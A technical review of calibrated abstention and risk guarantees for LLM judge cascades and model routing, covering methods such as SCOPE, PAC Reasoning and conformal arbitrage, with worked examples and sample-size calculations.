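To see whether the cascade abstains on pairs that people also find hard, Jung and colleagues collected three to five new annotations for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. With a 90% target, the average share of annotators who chose the majority's response was 0.815 on pairs where the cascade abstained and 0.902 on pairs it judged, a statistically significant difference. Differences in length and wording between the two responses in a pair were not significantly larger in either group, so the cascade probably did not rely on them when abstaining.

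A share of 0.815 indicates more disagreement than it may seem to, because annotators flipping coins would average 0.75 in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. Still, the two groups overlap a lot, since the standard deviation within each was about 0.16 to 0.18, roughly twice the difference between the averages. In one of the paper's examples, Mistral-7B judged a pair of summaries even though only 60% of the annotators agreed on it.

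Leaving out contested pairs can change the result of an evaluation, even if the cascade judges every other pair correctly. Suppose a developer compares chatbots X and Y on 1,000 prompts. The cascade judges 600 of them and prefers X on 360, so X seems to win 60% of the time. If people would prefer X on only 120 of the other 400, then X wins on 480 of the 1,000 prompts, and Y is the better chatbot by this measure.

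The judgments it does make can also be wrong in a consistent direction. With a 90% target, up to 60 of the 600 judgments may differ from people's preferences. If all 60 favour X, people are split evenly across the 600 prompts. This is a realistic concern. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) warn in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that judges' biases, such as favouring their own outputs, can distort comparisons between models.

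Having people judge the abstained pairs solves the problem of missing prompts, but it doesn't remove bias from the judgments the cascade has already made. To address that bias, the developer would have to check agreement separately for the pairs where the judge prefers X and those where it prefers Y.

### Ties

Jung and colleagues excluded ties, where people find two responses equally good, when they compared confidence scores. The labels in their TL;DR and Chatbot Arena experiments have no option for a tie, but those in Auto-J do. GPT-4 agreed with humans on only 63.2% of the Auto-J pairs when it judged all of them, and Jung and colleagues suggest that the tie option may be the reason.

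An operator can remove ties from the calibration set because people have already labelled it, but in use nobody knows which pairs people would call ties. Suppose a judge that must always pick a winner agrees with people on 85% of the pairs that have one. If 20% of the pairs it judges are ties, and each counts as an error, its overall agreement falls to 68%. The operator should therefore keep ties in the calibration data and either let the judge declare a tie or decide beforehand how to score its choice on tied pairs.

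### Results with newer judges

No one seems to have published a rerun of the original experiments with a cascade of judges from 2025 or 2026. The closest studies change the task, the guarantee or both.

*Localize-Then-Decide* applied the original rule to newer open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but had them pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 responses instead of the better of two. With 10 responses, a target of 81% and δ = 0.10, GPT-OSS-120B met the target in only 61–70% of splits, depending on the dataset. With Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the success rate fell from 82% with 5 responses to 50% with 20. Each split used half the data for calibration and half for testing, so test noise alone could explain the shortfall with 5 responses, but not with 20.

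The paper's printed version of the original rule also contains an error. If the strictest threshold fails its test, the program accepts every case instead of none, which would break the guarantee. But coverage was well below 100% and varied little between splits, so the error probably had little effect on the results, if the code contained it at all.

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) revisited the task of choosing between two responses, with GPT-4 as the judge, using the original data and another 500 examples from AlpacaEval. In both datasets, a higher Simulated Annotators score did not always mean higher agreement with people. This can reduce coverage but does not break the guarantee.

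Evidence on newer judges' confidence is limited. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model judged which of two stories was more similar to a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with people 92.8% of the time when it gave a 5, and at about chance level when it gave a 2 or 3. Stated confidence was more useful here than for GPT-4 in 2024, but the judge gave a 5 in only 69 cases. If 64 of those were agreements, the upper bound on disagreement at δ = 0.10 is about 13%, so these data could support a target of 85% agreement but not 90%.

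Human examples still help recent models. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested frontier models as judges of how AI agents handle private information. Their verdicts moved closer to each other and to the researchers' own labels when they were shown people's annotations of other responses to the same prompt. Simulated Annotators uses examples from different prompts, so *PrivacyAlign* tested a related but different technique.

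Cascades can still save money. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades matched the accuracy of the best single language model judge on seven evaluation datasets at 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost. Their thresholds were tuned on one part of the data and tested on another, with no guarantee on the error rate.

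## What have later judging methods changed?

Later methods keep the core of Jung and colleagues' cascade, a confidence score with a calibrated threshold. Some compute the score differently, some use several judges for each pair, and some use a different kind of judgment.

### Asking in both orders

Model judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, propose a score that registers this as uncertainty. The program shows the judge each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and reads off the probability that the judge gives to response A each time. It averages the two probabilities to get p̄ and computes the entropy:

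s = −[ p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄) ]

The entropy peaks at 0.69 when p̄ is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as p̄ approaches 0 or 1. It measures uncertainty, so the pipeline accepts a judgment when s is at or below a cut-off.

Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second. Asked only once, it would favour A or B depending on the order. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.70, which has an entropy of 0.61. If the judge had given A 0.95 in both orders, the entropy would be 0.20. An entropy cut-off of 0.33 would accept the consistent judgment and reject the inconsistent one.

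Entropy ranks pairs only by how far p̄ is from 0.5, so a threshold on the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄ would accept exactly the same pairs. Averaging over both orders helps, but it cannot detect a bias that survives the swap, such as a preference for longer responses, because the judge would be equally confident in both orders. The method also needs the judge's token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

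### Just under the target on average

SCOPE chooses its threshold by the LEC rule, so its theorem has the same gap. Badshah and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs without ties from each of three datasets of human preferences. Their judges were three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B, all from 2024. They randomly split the pairs 1,000 times, each time using half for calibration and half for testing. With a 10% target, the average error rate among accepted judgments was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and dataset.

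Each cell in the table gives coverage at that target, first for a plainly tuned threshold on the judge's probability in a single order, then for SCOPE.

| Dataset | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 10.2% → 24.6% | 56.6% → 50.4% | 42.6% → 50.2% | 39.6% → 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 43.0% → 59.4% | 82.7% → 89.2% | 95.7% → 98.3% | 87.2% → 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 29.7% → 43.0% | 53.0% → 46.6% | 53.2% → 55.1% | 56.5% → 58.3% |

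SCOPE accepted more pairs than the tuned threshold in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, the tuned threshold missed the target, with average error rates of 12.4% and 11.4%. SCOPE's gains must come from asking in both orders, because its calibration rule leaves a margin and so, for any given score, accepts no more calibration pairs than plain tuning does.

The very high coverage on RewardBench is weak evidence of how well abstention works, because Qwen 32B, asked in both orders, agreed with people on 89.4% of all the pairs and had to reject very few to reach 90%. Stricter targets are much harder to meet. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, coverage was 1.8% for Qwen 7B and 7.2% for Llama.

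As with conformal risk control, when the average error rate is this close to the target, many individual splits exceed it. Badshah and colleagues also tested Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to compare responses. Its error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% across splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. If the error rates were roughly normally distributed, about 47% of splits exceeded the 10% target, and 17% exceeded 12%. Some of this variation is noise from testing on only about 380 accepted pairs, but the share above 10% would be close to half even without it.

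Badshah and colleagues also flipped a random share of the calibration labels and left the test labels unchanged. Llama's coverage on Chatbot Arena fell from 58.4% with no flips to 33.1% with 5% flipped and 6.4% with 10% flipped. Like labels from a single annotator, random flips make a good judge look worse than it is, so the true error rate stayed below the target. Annotators who share the judge's biases would make it look better than it is, and the true error rate could then exceed the target.

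### Was the old score worse?

SCOPE's score ranked judgments better than Simulated Annotators in all six comparisons. With Qwen 14B on MT-Bench, SCOPE scored a judgment people agreed with above one they disagreed with 78% of the time, compared with 60% for Simulated Annotators. SCOPE also needs two prompts per pair instead of five.

Badshah and colleagues tested a coarser version of Simulated Annotators than Jung and colleagues' original. The original averages five probabilities, whereas this version counts five votes, so its score can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Combined with the original threshold tests, it accepted 17–23% of MT-Bench pairs at a 10% target, while SCOPE accepted 25–54%. With so few possible scores, the pipeline could in effect accept only unanimous votes. The original tests are also designed to give a high-probability guarantee, which reduces coverage. The experiment therefore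 doesn't establish how SCOPE's score compares with the original score under the same guarantee.

Jin and colleagues keep the simulated annotators but train a small neural network to turn their probabilities into a score. The network learns to rank judgments that people agree with above the others, using about 3,000 extra examples per dataset. Its inputs come from prompting the judge with every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, that makes 155 prompts per pair.

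In a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, the new score raised coverage on Chatbot Arena from 51.8% to 56.4% at an 85% agreement target. The share of splits that met the target rose from 90.2% to 92.7%. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless responses, that share rose from 46.9% to 51.6%, still far below the 90% required by δ = 0.10. Across two cascades and four datasets, the new score reached 90% in only two of eight cases. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to scores that do not rise steadily with agreement, but that alone cannot invalidate the guarantee, and 52% is too low for test noise to explain.

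### Several judges on one pair

Better verdicts can help more than a better confidence score. In another SCOPE experiment, Qwen 7B gave five sampled verdicts on each MT-Bench pair, and the majority agreed with people 84.3% of the time, compared with 73.8% when the same model was asked in both orders. With a 20% error target, an operator could accept all the majority verdicts, whereas SCOPE accepted 80.2% of its own. However, larger majorities were no more likely to be right, so the size of the majority was useless as a confidence score.

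Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, calibrate such combinations of judges as a whole. Each judge's score is its probability for response A minus 0.5, so the sign gives the preference and the size gives the confidence. Cheng and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores of three judges:

- **Score averaging** applies one threshold to the size of the average score.
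- **Decision voting** lets a judge vote only if its own score clears a shared threshold. The pipeline accepts a response that gets at least two votes.
- **MC³** also takes a vote, but gives each judge its own threshold. Calibration first estimates the ratios between the thresholds, then raises or lowers them all together.

Separate thresholds help because score distributions differ between models. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, one model needs a threshold of about 0.05 and another needs about 0.20. With a shared threshold of 0.20, the first model might never vote. MC³ would keep the thresholds in a ratio of one to four.

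The loss counts accepted wrong judgments as a share of all pairs, so the guarantee limits the accepted-error rate per query. Raising the thresholds can remove votes but cannot turn a majority for A into a majority for B, so it never increases the loss. Conformal risk control therefore applies to averaging and voting without the gap in SCOPE's theorem.

The proof for MC³ has a gap because the ratios depend on the calibration pairs but not on the next pair, which breaks the symmetry that conformal risk control requires. The resulting distortion is probably small because there are only two ratios to estimate, and setting them on separate data would remove it.

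### What the extra judges bought

Cheng and colleagues collected 1,800 pairs of chatbot replies, 600 from each of three sources: emotional support conversations (ESConv), long-running social chats (MSC), and dialogues from English exams (DREAM). Three members of the research team labelled every pair and settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows coverage with a 10% limit, averaged over five splits:

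| Judges | ESConv | MSC | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 81.5% | 34.6% | 46.3% |
| One model, asked in both orders | 84.7% | 34.8% | 47.9% |
| One model, three prompts, voting | 97.3% | 49.5% | 56.6% |
| Three models, shared threshold, voting | 84.6% | 36.4% | 44.9% |

Prompting the strongest model with three different wordings worked better than prompting three models once each. MC³ raised the three models' coverage on MSC to 46.2%, still below the single model's 49.5%. SCOPE's two-order score barely helped on these data, so its benefit depends on how much position bias the judge has.

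The 10% limit applies to accepted errors as a share of all queries, so selective risk, the error rate among accepted judgments, can be much higher. On MSC, voting with one model accepted 49.5% of pairs, and its accepted errors made up 9.7% of all pairs, so roughly one accepted judgment in five was wrong. On ESConv, where the pipeline accepted nearly all pairs, roughly one in ten was wrong.

Calibrating each judge separately and then taking a vote did not stay within even this limit. The accepted-error rate was 11.8% on ESConv, 13.9% on MSC and 15.4% on DREAM. The calibration had measured the errors of individual judges, not those of their combined vote.

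The calibration sets also contained fewer independent cases than pairs. Four models replied to each conversation, and Cheng and colleagues compared every two replies, so each conversation supplies six pairs. Half of a dataset is about 300 pairs but only 50 conversations. Because new pairs come from new conversations, a valid rule would treat each conversation as one case, with its average loss. Ignoring ties, this would lower the highest allowed calibration error rate from 9.7% to 8.2%. Conformal risk control with a single score exceeded the 10% limit on average in 12 of 33 tests, by up to 8.5 percentage points. The grouping of pairs by conversation may have contributed, but the results are also noisy because there were only five splits.

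### Choosing the best of many

A judge can also check facts instead of comparing two texts, as in the web-search pipeline by Badshah and colleagues. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, judges pick the best of several responses.

Choosing the best of several responses is harder than comparing two, partly because the top probability no longer shows how close the choice is. Suppose a judge gives its favourite out of ten responses a probability of 0.40. If the other nine have 0.067 each, the favourite is well ahead. If one of them has 0.38, the top two are nearly tied. A threshold on the top probability cannot distinguish these cases. With two responses, the problem does not arise because the top probability determines the other one.

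In the paper's data, a stricter threshold often gave lower agreement with people than a looser one. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, this happened in 14% of threshold comparisons with 5 responses and in 34% with 20 responses.

The proposed method first narrows the field:

1. Rank the responses by their average probability across simulated annotators. Use the calibration set to find a shortlist length k such that the response people prefer is among the top k at least 90% of the time.
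2. Pick a winner from the shortlist, and use its lead over the runner-up as the confidence score. Choose the threshold by fixed sequence testing, with a 10% error target, on the calibration cases whose preferred response made the shortlist.

Multiplying the two rates gives the promise: at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement among accepted cases, with probability 1 − δ.

The multiplication assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred response no more often among accepted cases than among all cases. The paper states this assumption and reports data that support it. Another problem is that the shortlist's guarantee holds only on average. For some calibration sets, the shortlist misses the preferred response more than 10% of the time, so the proof does not establish the high-probability guarantee.

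An operator could get the same guarantee more simply by choosing k on separate data, then running the threshold test on all accepted calibration cases and counting every wrong winner as an error, whether or not the preferred response made the shortlist. The lead over the runner-up is then an ordinary confidence score, and learn-then-test can guarantee 81% agreement directly.

With 10 responses and δ = 0.10, GPT-OSS-120B judged 64–72% of cases, depending on the dataset, and met the 81% target in 95–97% of splits. The original rule covered only 41–49% of cases and met the target much less often.

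Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on more summary cases when it could abstain than when it judged every case. It agreed on 58% of cases when it judged all of them. With the shortlist, it judged 70% and agreed on 89% of those, which is 62% of all cases. This is possible because the new scoring can pick a different winner, but it uses the same five sets of probabilities. In a variant that cannot change the winner, the judge would have been right on only about 9% of the cases it left out, no better than picking one of ten responses at random.

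The labels are also partly assumed. The datasets contain human comparisons of pairs of responses. Where a prompt had too few responses, the researchers added some from other models, which they instructed to imitate a response that people had not preferred. No person checked that the preferred response was better than the added ones.

The table below gives one result for each method. The datasets, judges and targets differ, so the coverage figures do not rank the methods.

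| Method | Guarantee | Calibration cases | Confidence score | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | High-probability, selective risk | 500 | Average of five simulated annotators | Summaries, 90% agreement target: 55.7% coverage, met in 90.8% of splits |
| Jin and colleagues | High-probability, selective risk | 500 | Trained network | Chatbot Arena, 85% agreement target: 56.4% coverage, met in 92.7% of splits |
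| SCOPE, by Badshah and colleagues | Average, selective risk (proof has a gap) | 1,000 | Average over both orders | MT-Bench, Llama 70B, 10% error target: 54.3% coverage, 9.8% average error |
| Cheng and colleagues | Average, accepted-error rate per query | About 300 pairs from 50 conversations | Vote over three prompts | MSC, 10% limit: 49.5% coverage, accepted errors on 9.7% of all pairs |
| *Localize-Then-Decide* | High-probability, selective risk (needs an extra assumption, and proof has a gap) | About 1,500 | Lead over the runner-up in a shortlist | Best of 10 summaries, GPT-OSS-120B, 81% agreement target: 70% coverage, met in 96.8% of splits |

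## What can be bounded besides the error rate against the truth?

The guarantees so far compare accepted answers with correct answers or with people's choices, so someone has to label the calibration cases. The email company could instead compare the small model with the large one. If it would otherwise send every email to the large model, it may only want to know how much worse the results get when the small model answers some of them. It may also want to limit its costs or the share of emails it escalates. The same statistical tests work for all of these limits, but a pipeline can meet any of them even if many of its answers are wrong.

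### A fast model and a slow one

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) applies this idea to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", an older name for a high-probability guarantee.) It pairs a slow model of this kind with a fast one that skips most of the working:

1. The fast model answers every question, and the program computes an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. One version is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to each token (word or part of a word) in its answer. Another is 1 minus the average of ten stated confidences.
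2. On calibration questions, the program measures how much worse the fast answer is than the slow one. If a question goes to the slow model, the loss is 0.
3. For each uncertainty threshold on a preset list, the program computes an upper confidence bound on the average loss over all questions.
4. It chooses a threshold by fixed sequence testing, starting with the one that accepts the fewest fast answers and requiring each bound to be within the tolerance. If none passes, the slow model answers everything.

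For questions with a known answer, the loss is 1 if the fast model is wrong and the slow one is right, and 0 otherwise. For open-ended text, the loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the meaning of the two models' answers.

The main experiments used two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each, on maths problems (MATH-500), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and open-ended requests (Arena-Hard). The table gives averages over 100 random splits with δ = 0.05, using the token-probability score:

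| Benchmark | Tolerance | Observed loss | Sent to slow model | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3% | 2.1% | 21% | 38% |
| ZebraLogic | 8% | 6.2% | 23% | 23% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.08 (text difference) | 0.06 | about 20% | about 40% |

On ZebraLogic, the dollar cost fell by 57%, much more than the number of tokens, because the slow model's tokens cost three times as much. At the reported prices and token counts, the savings would cover the cost of calibrating on 500 puzzles after roughly 700 more puzzles.

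The savings on any one split can differ widely from the average. On MATH-500, the share of questions sent to the slow model had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across splits. The fast model was also close to meeting the 3% tolerance by itself, since a learned router that sent only 2% of the questions to the slow model had a loss of 4.4%.

### A bound that is too small

The measured loss stayed within the tolerance in 89 of 100 splits on MATH-500 and 85 on ZebraLogic, compared with 36 and 0 for plain tuning. Noise in the test sets may explain part of the shortfall from 95, but the upper confidence bound is also too small.

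To save calls to the slow model, the program draws calibration questions at random, with repeats, and sends each draw to the slow model with probability one half. The bound accounts for the noise from these draws but not for the fact that the 300 calibration questions are themselves a sample, as *PAC Reasoning* acknowledges. With the settings used in the experiments, the two sources of noise are about equally large, so by a rough calculation the chance of approving a threshold just above the tolerance is about 12% instead of 5%.

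The bound also relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when losses are rare. In a simulation with 500 cases, a 1% tolerance and no repeated draws, thresholds chosen with this approximation exceeded the tolerance 11.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for those chosen with the exact binomial test.

An operator can avoid both problems by running the slow model once on every calibration question and using the exact test. This is stricter. With 300 questions, a 3% tolerance and δ = 0.05, a threshold passes only if it has at most 3 losses.

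### The slow model's own errors

If the pipeline gives a wrong answer, the slow model would have been either right or wrong on that question. The first case counts towards the relative loss, and the second towards the slow model's own error rate. Therefore

pipeline's error rate ≤ slow model's error rate + relative loss

Suppose the email company limits the relative loss to 3%. If the large model sends 2% of emails to the wrong department, the pipeline sends at most 5% there. If the large model sends 40% there, the pipeline can send up to 43% there without violating the guarantee.

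In the experiments on ZebraLogic with a tolerance of 9%, the average relative loss was 7.1%, but 15.8% of the pipeline's answers were wrong. On MATH-500 with a tolerance of 4%, the average relative loss was 2.6%, and 5.9% of the answers were wrong.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) defend this way of measuring loss in *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, which presents a version of the method that updates the threshold as queries arrive. They argue that the user has already accepted the slow model's errors by choosing to trust it, and that correct answers are not available in use. The version for separate groups of queries, in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is also meant to bound only the extra loss from not using the slow model.

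This is a fair defence if the company would have used the large model for every email. But the department still doesn't know how many of its emails belong elsewhere. To find out, the company could label a random sample of 200 emails and check the large model on them. If the large model gets 6 wrong, its error rate is at most 5.8% at δ = 0.05. If a separate test limits the relative loss to 3%, also at δ = 0.05, the pipeline's error rate is at most 8.8% with probability at least 90%. The company could reuse the 200 labels if it replaced the small model, since they only concern the large one.

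### Calibrating without human labels

A relative guarantee has the practical advantage that the slow model can supply the labels. The company could run both models on stored emails and count an accepted answer as a loss whenever the slow model names a different department. With 300 emails and a 3% tolerance, the exact test allows disagreement on 1% of them. With 5,000 emails it allows about 2.6%, and labeling the extra 4,700 requires only model calls.

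Some relative losses still need labels. The loss that *PAC Reasoning* uses for maths and logic depends on the correct answers. The text-similarity loss doesn't, but an average of 0.06 is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many answers are wrong.

Counting disagreements also has drawbacks. A disagreement counts against the small model even when the small model is right, and if both models send an email to the same wrong department, the mistake isn't counted. A 3% limit on disagreement keeps the pipeline's error rate within 3 percentage points of the large model's, in either direction. If the large model is wrong 40% of the time, the pipeline must therefore be wrong at least 37% of the time.

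### Deciding before any answer exists

A cascade uses tokens on the fast model even for questions that it then escalates. With a fixed uncertainty threshold of 0.05, one of the baselines in *PAC Reasoning* sent 77% of the ZebraLogic puzzles to the slow model and used 35% more tokens than the slow model alone.

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, avoid this with a gate that reads only the query. A simple classifier estimates whether the cheap model is safe to use, and the gate sends the query to that model if the estimate meets a threshold. A query is unsafe if the cheap model would get it wrong and the expensive one would get it right, so queries that both get wrong count as safe. The method bounds the share of unsafe queries among those sent to the cheap model, which is a relative version of selective risk.

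The experiments used Mixtral-8x7B as the cheap model and GPT-4 as the expensive one, which cost 24.5 times as much. The failure probability was 10%.

| | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on unsafe share | 30% | 20% |
| Queries sent to Mixtral | 36.7% | 90.3% |
| Unsafe share among these | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Unsafe share if Mixtral answered everything | 35.4% | 21.6% |
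| Cost saved | 35% | 87% |

The limits are loose because the gate is weak. A safe query scored higher than an unsafe one about 58% of the time on GSM8K and 68% on MMLU, compared with 50% for guessing. To meet the 30% limit on GSM8K, the gate has to let safe queries through at 1.28 times the rate of unsafe ones. For a 5% limit, the required ratio is 10.4, which this gate is very unlikely to reach.

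A gate that decides this early can't use any signal from the answer itself, such as low token probabilities or disagreement between repeated runs. In this case the saving hardly justifies losing those signals. If Mixtral had first answered every GSM8K query and the pipeline had escalated the same share, the cost saving would have dropped from 35% to about 33%. A slightly better confidence score could make up that difference. A gate makes more sense when the fast model is expensive too, as on ZebraLogic, where it wrote nearly half as many tokens as the slow one.

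The guarantee also has the same flaw as *COIN*'s, because Uddin and Bauer search the calibration scores for the lowest passing threshold without a correction. They check that the unsafe share changes steadily with the threshold, but this doesn't fix the flaw. They mention fixed sequence testing as a stricter alternative. Their results come from a single split of the data and so can't show how often the limit would fail.

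### Limits on cost

*C3PO* (Valkanas, Pal and colleagues, 2025) limits how often a query costs more than a set budget. Suppose the email company adds a medium model, and the three models cost 1, 5 and 20 cents per email. An email that stops at the medium model costs 6 cents, and one that reaches the large model costs 26. If at most 10% of emails may cost more than 6 cents, at most 10% may reach the large model, and the average cost is at most 8 cents.

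The method uses one set of unlabelled questions to look for the thresholds that give the least disagreement with the strongest model, and a second set to check the cost. With 100 questions in the second set and a 10% limit, at most 9 may exceed the budget, because conformal risk control adds one error to the count as a margin, and (9 + 1)/101 is just under 10%.

With one threshold, the guarantee holds on average, because escalating more can only raise the cost. With several thresholds, the program searches many combinations and keeps the one with the least disagreement among those that pass the cost check. The theorem covers thresholds fixed in advance, so it doesn't account for this search.

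In 300 runs, the share of test questions over budget exceeded its limit only once. The guarantee holds only on average, so if the cascades had used their full allowance, the share would have exceeded the limit far more often, perhaps in nearly half of the runs. The chosen thresholds probably kept the share well below the limit, and Valkanas and colleagues note that their method sometimes leaves part of the budget unused.

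They also bound the disagreement with the strongest model, but very loosely. With 150 questions, three models and ten possible values per threshold, the bound allows 32 percentage points more disagreement than the best thresholds within the budget would give. Disagreement isn't always harmful, though. On MATH-500, a cascade of Llama models got 62.5% of the problems right at $0.0019 per problem, while the strongest model, with a majority vote over several samples, got 57% right at $0.0053.

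### Limits on escalations

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) uses learn-then-test to limit the share of cases escalated. The loss is 1 if a case escalates and 0 otherwise, so this test needs no labels. The p-value is the usual binomial one, except that it counts escalations among all calibration cases instead of errors among accepted ones, and uses the budget in place of α. Fixed sequence testing starts with the threshold that escalates the fewest cases. With a budget of 30% and δ = 0.10, the measured escalation rate exceeded the budget in 3.0% to 8.6% of 500 random splits, depending on the setup.

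As Pona and colleagues point out, a pipeline can always meet an escalation budget by never escalating. An error target may not be achievable. This is also why meeting an escalation budget guarantees nothing about errors. The test doesn't use the correctness of the answers, so its result would be the same if every accepted answer were wrong.

To meet both limits, the company can run two sequences of tests in opposite directions. The error tests start at the strictest threshold and move down, while the budget tests start at the most permissive one and move up. With each sequence at level 0.05, any threshold that both approve meets both limits with probability at least 90%. For the small model and the 10% target for selective risk, the results are:

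| Threshold | Emails escalated | Error target approved | 60% budget approved | 50% budget approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 380 of 500 | yes | no | no |
| 0.90 | 280 of 500 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.85 | 200 of 500 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.80 | 140 of 500 | no | yes | yes |

With a 60% budget, the company can use a threshold of 0.90. With a 50% budget, no threshold meets both limits, so the company has to raise the budget, relax the error target, or improve the small model or its score. More labels might also help, since 0.85 failed for lack of evidence and may meet the error target.

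Some pairs of limits cannot both be met, even with a perfect score. If the small model would get 20% of all emails wrong, the pipeline has to escalate at least 11% of all emails to bring selective risk down to 10%. It would then accept the small model's answers on the 80% of emails it gets right and on about 9% that it gets wrong.

### Trading one objective against another

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses one threshold to balance a main objective, such as low cost or helpfulness, against a guardrail, such as accuracy or safety. A "Primary" model serves the main objective, and a "Guardian", either a model or a person, serves the guardrail.

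The Primary scores every possible answer. The pipeline keeps all answers that score within λ of the best one, so here λ is a gap between scores. If only one is left, the pipeline accepts it. Otherwise the Guardian picks from the shortlist. Suppose the Primary gives billing 0.80, refunds 0.60 and legal 0.10. With λ = 0.1, the pipeline accepts billing. With λ = 0.3, the Guardian chooses between billing and refunds.

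The loss is the Guardian's highest score for any answer minus its highest score for an answer on the shortlist. If the Guardian gives legal 0.9, billing 0.4 and refunds 0.3, a shortlist of billing and refunds has a loss of 0.5. Raising λ can only lengthen the shortlist, so it never increases the loss, and conformal risk control can guarantee a bound on the average loss. The guarantee covers only the guardrail. For the main objective, the program chooses the smallest λ that passes, which leaves as many cases as possible to the Primary.

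In one experiment, the main objective was low cost and the guardrail was accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The Primary was GPT-4.1 nano and the Guardian was GPT-4.1. The loss was 1 if the Guardian was right but its answer was missing from the shortlist, so a 5% limit means that average accuracy drops by at most 5 percentage points compared with using the Guardian for everything. The table shows averages over 30 splits with 400 calibration questions:

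| Limit on loss | Accuracy | Sent to Guardian | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 55.9% | 0% | $0.03 |
| 25% | 62.1% | 27.7% | $0.19 |
| 15% | 71.4% | 44.9% | $0.30 |
| 5% | 80.6% | 78.9% | $0.52 |
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | 100% | $0.62 |

The guarantee held, but most of the improvement over the Primary came from using the Guardian more often. Choosing between the models at random, at the same average cost, gave accuracy within about 3 percentage points of the calibrated rule, and was slightly more accurate at the 25% limit. Even with the 5% limit, 19.4% of the answers were wrong, mostly because the Guardian was wrong on 16.7%.

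The other main experiment tested the tradeoff between helpfulness and safety on 3,552 prompts, each with two replies, one that people judged more helpful and one they judged safer. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and the average safety loss stayed within every limit tested. But the Guardian was a rule that looked up the human safety labels, so it always identified the safer reply. In practice, a model or a person would have to make that judgment, and the guarantee would not cover their mistakes. The method also requires a fixed list of possible answers, so free text would need a different loss.

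## How much labelled data is needed, and when is a target out of reach?

More labels would probably get the email company's rejected threshold of 0.85 approved if its true risk is 8%, but would only make rejection more certain if the risk is 12%. A short calculation before buying labels shows how many are needed and which targets are out of reach with any number of labels.

### The smallest set that can pass

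Suppose a threshold accepts n calibration cases and every one is right. If its true risk were exactly α, this would happen with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Learn-then-test therefore approves the threshold only if

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, give the same formula. With δ = 0.10, the minimum is:

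| Risk target | One model | Each of three models sharing δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 33 |
| 5% | 45 | 67 |
| 1% | 230 | 339 |

Halving the target roughly doubles the minimum number of cases. Reducing δ, the chance of an unlucky calibration set, has a smaller effect. Cutting it from 10% to 1% also only doubles the minimum, from 22 to 44 at a 10% target. The average-guarantee rule that Badshah and colleagues use for model judges can be met with 1/α accepted cases, which is 10, 20 and 100 for targets of 10%, 5% and 1%, but its guarantee is weaker and its proof has a gap.

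These counts refer to accepted cases. At 10% coverage, a 1% target requires 2,300 emails to produce 230 accepted ones. In a cascade, the last model usually determines how many emails are needed. Suppose the small model accepts 44% of emails, a medium model accepts half of the rest, and the large model accepts 30% of what remains. The large model accepts 8.4% of all emails, so the company needs about 393 emails to get the 33 that this stage requires, even if none of the 33 is wrong.

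If the company labels a random sample and then scores it, low coverage multiplies the number of emails it must label by the same factor. It can avoid much of this extra labelling by scoring the emails first. The test for selective risk uses only emails at or above the threshold, so the company needs to label only those at or above the lowest candidate threshold. Low coverage then mostly means more model calls and a longer wait.

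### When some accepted answers are wrong

In practice, thresholds let some errors through, and each error raises the minimum number of accepted cases needed to pass. The table gives this minimum for δ = 0.10. The last column gives the chance that a threshold with a true risk of 5% passes a 10% target with that many accepted cases.

| Errors | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target | Chance of passing at 10% if the true risk is 5% |
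|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 | 32% |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 | 43% |
| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 | 51% |
| 5 | 91 | 184 | 926 | 70% |
| 10 | 152 | 306 | 1,538 | 86% |

A company that collects only the minimum of 22 accepted cases will fail two times in three, even if its threshold's risk is half the limit. It needs about 130 accepted cases for an 80% chance of passing.

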